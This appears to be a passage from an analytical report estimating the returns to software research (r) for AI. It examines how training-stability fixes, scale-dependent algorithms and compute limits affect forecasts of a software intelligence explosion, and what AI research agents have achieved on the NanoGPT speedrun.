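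*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so it sets r at 1.

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of r, which *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes. The median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, and central estimates for other software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that test logical formulas. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is higher, about 1 to 4, because Epoch AI's estimates leave out most improvements made after pretraining and many new capabilities. They then roughly halve this range for a world where hardware has stopped growing.

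| Estimate | r on past data | r with fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | not estimated |
| Eth and Davidson, AI software in general | about 1 to 4 | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, language models | 1 | not estimated |

If AI systems multiply the labor but compute for experiments stays constant, only the one-third weight on labor counts, so r falls by a factor of three, to 0.32.

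The growth rate of efficiency is an especially uncertain input. The Epoch AI explainer gives a range of 2 to 50 times a year. Combined with research effort that triples every year, that range puts r between 0.63 and 3.6. The explainer's best guess of 10 times a year gives an r of 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues add that r alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates, because better training methods produce more capable AI researchers, not just more of them. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15 percent.

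They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, this is a gain of about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

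The conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 31 percent per point. If r were 2, it would fall to just under 8 percent, and even the current estimate of 9 percent would exceed it.

### How enabling fixes distort r

An invented example can illustrate how far a stability fix can move the estimate of r. Suppose cumulative research effort rises from 100 to 800 researcher-years while measured efficiency rises eightfold. Then r is ln 8/ln 8, or 1.

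Suppose some of this effort went into fixes that only made larger models possible. Regressions over published models attribute almost none of the measured gain to such fixes, but researcher counts include the people who worked on them. If stability work took 10 of the first 100 researcher-years and 320 of the 800, its share rose from 10 to 40 percent. The effort that produced the measured gain then grew 5.3-fold, from 90 to 480 researcher-years, so the r of that research is 1.24. If the share had stayed at 10 percent, this effort would also have grown eightfold, and the estimate of 1 would have been correct.

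Growing compute biases r in the other direction. Suppose half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from applying an already known scale-dependent method to larger compute budgets. New research then accounts for a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and r is 0.5.

That share is realistic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155 times more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about half the first. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If effort tripled every year, r would be 0.83 and 0.37 respectively.

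A single stability fix could produce this bias. In the earlier example, lifting the ten-billion-parameter cap gave no gain at first, but a 21-fold gain after compute had grown a thousandfold. If research effort grew eightfold over the same period and discovered nothing else, an analyst who measured progress against the capped method would calculate an r of 1.46. If compute had stayed at its starting level, the same research would have produced no gain.

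An analyst could also count gains in reach as research output. If fixes that permit larger models doubled the value of the research in the first example, output would rise 16-fold and r would be 1.33. That figure fairly describes what the researchers achieved, since developers with growing budgets did benefit. But researchers on fixed hardware could not get the extra factor of 2, so 1.33 is the wrong number for forecasting a software intelligence explosion.

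| Treatment of the invented data | Growth in effort | Growth in output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8× | 8× | 1.00 |
| Leave out effort on stability | 5.3× | 8× | 1.24 |
| Leave out gains from growing compute | 8× | 2.8× | 0.50 |
| Leave out both | 5.3× | 2.8× | 0.62 |
| Count gains in reach as output | 8× | 16× | 1.33 |

For fixed hardware, 0.62 is the most suitable of these figures, as long as the people who worked on stability could do equally good work on efficiency. None of the estimates of r above separates stability work from other research, so the size of this bias in real data is unknown.

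### Fixes that still pay on fixed hardware

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why better algorithms may be useless without more compute. In it, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 20 doesn't change it. If T also doubles to 20, capability is 400 with the better algorithms and 200 with the old ones. A stability fix that helps only by making larger training runs possible behaves the same way.

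Fixes that allow a better learning rate improve training immediately, but these gains end once the best rate is within the stable range, as it seemed to be in the Musec experiments. Avoiding rollbacks also has limited benefit, because a fix cannot save more compute than the rollbacks wasted.

Lower-precision arithmetic also helps when hardware is fixed, because the same chips can do more operations. They can also run more AI researchers or make them think faster. Eth and Davidson mention lower precision as one of several improvements whose gains multiply with those from better training, and suggest that together these improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two.

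But precision can fall only so far, because a 4-bit format has at most 16 values and a 2-bit format at most four. In the earlier example, where linear layers took 60 percent of the training time, even instantaneous multiplications would make the run only 2.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI systems quickly improve one part of training and then stall because the other parts have become the bottleneck.

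Reinforcement learning may offer more room for automated research to improve models, because a fix that raises the performance at which a run levels off produces a better final model on the same chips. It is less clear how many such fixes remain, since the benefits of those found so far overlap.

All these gains make models better, but an explosion needs a long series of doublings. Several one-time gains of 1.2x to 2.5x could speed up progress for a while without bringing r above 1.

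A company with fixed hardware can still make its largest training run larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company in that position could make its largest run ten times larger by giving up its experiments. In the capped example, going from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP makes the fix worth a factor of 1.5. But automated researchers would use the same chips for experiments, so the company would be trading future discoveries for a better model now. More efficient software could also let the company train larger models on the same chips, which would make fixes for large models useful again.

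### Scale-dependence as an argument for and against an explosion

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because progress at constant compute has been slower than it once appeared. With budgets growing, efficiency doubled about every 7 months, but at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it doubled about every 13 months. If the future resembles the past, progress on fixed hardware will be slower than earlier forecasts assumed. Even the 13-month doubling time may be too optimistic, because most of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from one invention, the transformer.

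The opposing argument is that future research may not resemble past research. Forethought imagines that each level of compute has its own pool of useful algorithms, which researchers can explore only once budgets reach that level. If AI systems take over research when the largest runs use 10³² FLOP instead of about 10²⁷, they may find many methods that nobody could test before. Larger budgets also make good methods easier to recognize. A new method that gains a factor of 3 in a small test can easily lose to a carefully tuned baseline, but a gain of 100 in a larger test would be obvious even with a poor implementation.

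Eth and Davidson raise the concern that past researchers may have picked the easiest algorithmic improvements at each new scale, and that on fixed hardware there would be no new scale to move to. Stability fixes fit this pattern fairly well. The first developers to reach a new scale will probably train cautiously, with low learning rates and frequent checkpoints, so automated researchers who arrived soon afterwards could gain by removing the need for caution. Those gains would be limited if compute then stayed constant.

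The slower past rate has more support because it comes from measurements, although these extrapolate from very small models. The possibility of richer pools at larger scales mostly makes any extrapolation less certain. It should widen the range of forecasts, but it is not evidence that r will be high.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a better reason for optimism about progress at fixed compute. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them, expecting their budgets to grow. With a fixed budget, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past data would then understate what researchers could achieve if they changed their goal. Stability researchers, for example, would stop developing fixes for models that nobody can afford to train and would work on learning rates, precision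 and reinforcement learning instead.

Forethought also concludes that if most algorithms depend on scale, a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than people had expected, because better algorithms would erode its effect more slowly. It adds that a plan to let training runs grow while discouraging algorithmic research would be harder to carry out. The second point applies strongly to stability fixes, since a company whose expensive runs keep diverging will look for a fix whether or not it has a research program on algorithms.

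### Whether finding a fix takes large runs

Automated researchers would be plentiful, but their experiments would compete for the same chips. Economists often combine compute, K, and labor, L, in the formula

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The lower ρ is, the less one input can replace the other. If both inputs start at 1 and ρ is negative, even unlimited labor cannot raise research effort by more than a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 32, which would still allow a dramatic acceleration for some time. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit, roughly 30-fold, for the same value of ρ. At ρ = −1 the limit is 2, which would hardly allow a dramatic acceleration.

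Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with labor, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Ho and Whitfill report that, in these estimates, labor is a good substitute for compute unless experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, in which case the two are very strong complements and extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

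The returns to automating stability research depend on whether a small model can reproduce the failure being studied. Suppose a company's chips can complete ten full-size tests a year. A million AI researchers could design better tests, but they could not run more than ten. If models a thousandth of the size reproduce the same failure, the chips can complete 10,000 tests a year, or 500 comparisons with 20 seeds each. Better software would not necessarily reduce the compute needed for a full-size test, because a company that needs less compute for a given result will usually use the rest to train a more capable model.

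Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two large-model training failures in small models at high learning rates and correctly predicted a divergence one model size ahead, which supports using small tests to study instability. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that automated researchers might skip many large experiments by predicting performance from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 this way, from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But such predictions extrapolate a smooth curve from successful runs, so they do not reveal a size at which training fails.

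The Epoch AI explainer quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other failures appear only after long training, as in Apertus's FP8 run.

These late failures also weaken one of Eth and Davidson's replies to the objection that training takes too long for an intelligence explosion. They suggest that if efficiency rises 30-fold, a company could make its training runs 3 times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 to train larger systems. That works for ordinary improvements, but researchers testing whether a method stays stable for 10 trillion tokens still have to train on most of those tokens, unless they find an early warning sign, such as growing attention logits.

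Small tests are therefore most useful after someone has identified the cause of a failure. Wortsman and colleagues already knew from large runs which failures to look for. A failure with an unknown cause may have to occur in a large run first, and automated researchers could then study it in small runs using little compute. This would limit how quickly the researchers discover new problems more than how quickly they solve them.

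### Whether each new scale brings new failures

Rising effort on stability research may also do no more than sustain existing progress. On this view, every large increase in model size exposes new failures that developers have to fix to stay on the usual scaling curve. PaLM had loss spikes despite z-loss, Moonshot added QK-Clip only when it scaled Muon up, and the K2-Horizon flagship required 40 rollbacks after many teams had worked on stability for years.

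Fixes accumulate, and other developers can copy them. QK normalization, for example, spread from a vision model to large language models. Kimi K2 had no loss spikes at a trillion parameters, so larger models are not always less stable. Copying a fix can take work. Motif had to redesign QK-Clip, but it did not have to discover the problem or invent clipping.

The same stability fixes remain useful for years, but changes in optimizer, attention design or number format can bring back problems they had solved. For example, the Muon optimizer caused attention logits to grow again in a model whose attention design ruled out the usual fix. New failures therefore come from new methods as well as from scale.

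Estimates of r, the returns to research, depend on why research gets harder. In the Jones model, it gets harder because efficiency has risen, but part of the difficulty may come from larger models. Past data cannot easily separate the two causes, since efficiency and model size rose together. On fixed hardware, the difficulty from size would stop growing, and researchers who had been keeping ever larger runs stable could work on efficiency instead. This is a reason to expect a higher r than the past suggests. But if automated researchers rapidly invented new optimizers and architectures, they would create new failures at the same model size and have to keep working to fix them.

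### What AI research agents have done

Agents have shown some ability to improve training recipes, at least for small models. A widely used test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. According to an October 2025 account reproduced in Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*, the starting recipe took 45 minutes on eight chips, and contributors had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025. By then the recipe included Muon, QK normalization and an FP8 output layer.

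In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money (summarized by Cunningham and colleagues). From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and further spending helped them much less than it helped people. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so another attempt might have leveled off earlier or later. Still, this pattern suggests that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle, which would mean a low return on adding more agents.

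The speedrun also gives agents little reason to look for an enabling fix, because it rewards time saved on one small model. A fix that permits a higher learning rate or faster arithmetic can improve the score, but one that only helps a model a hundred times larger cannot. A faster time also doesn't show whether the change would work in a larger model. The contest can therefore measure progress on fixed compute reasonably well without measuring an agent's ability to rescue a large run.

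That ability depends partly on finding the cause of a failure. Cunningham and colleagues, using the developers' own test results, report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. Diagnosing a loss spike is closer to debugging, so the models may be better at tuning a stable recipe than at discovering why an unstable one fails. However, a benchmark problem is only a rough substitute for a real training run.

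The laboratories' figures are more impressive but harder to interpret, because they are self-reported and measure activity, judgment or spending instead of improvements in training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

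In a more direct test, researchers would give agents a medium-sized training run that diverges, without telling them why. They would record how much compute the agents used to find a fix, compare the repaired run with the best workaround, and apply the fix unchanged to a model ten times larger. Repeating this with more agents but the same compute would show how far additional AI labor can replace large experiments.
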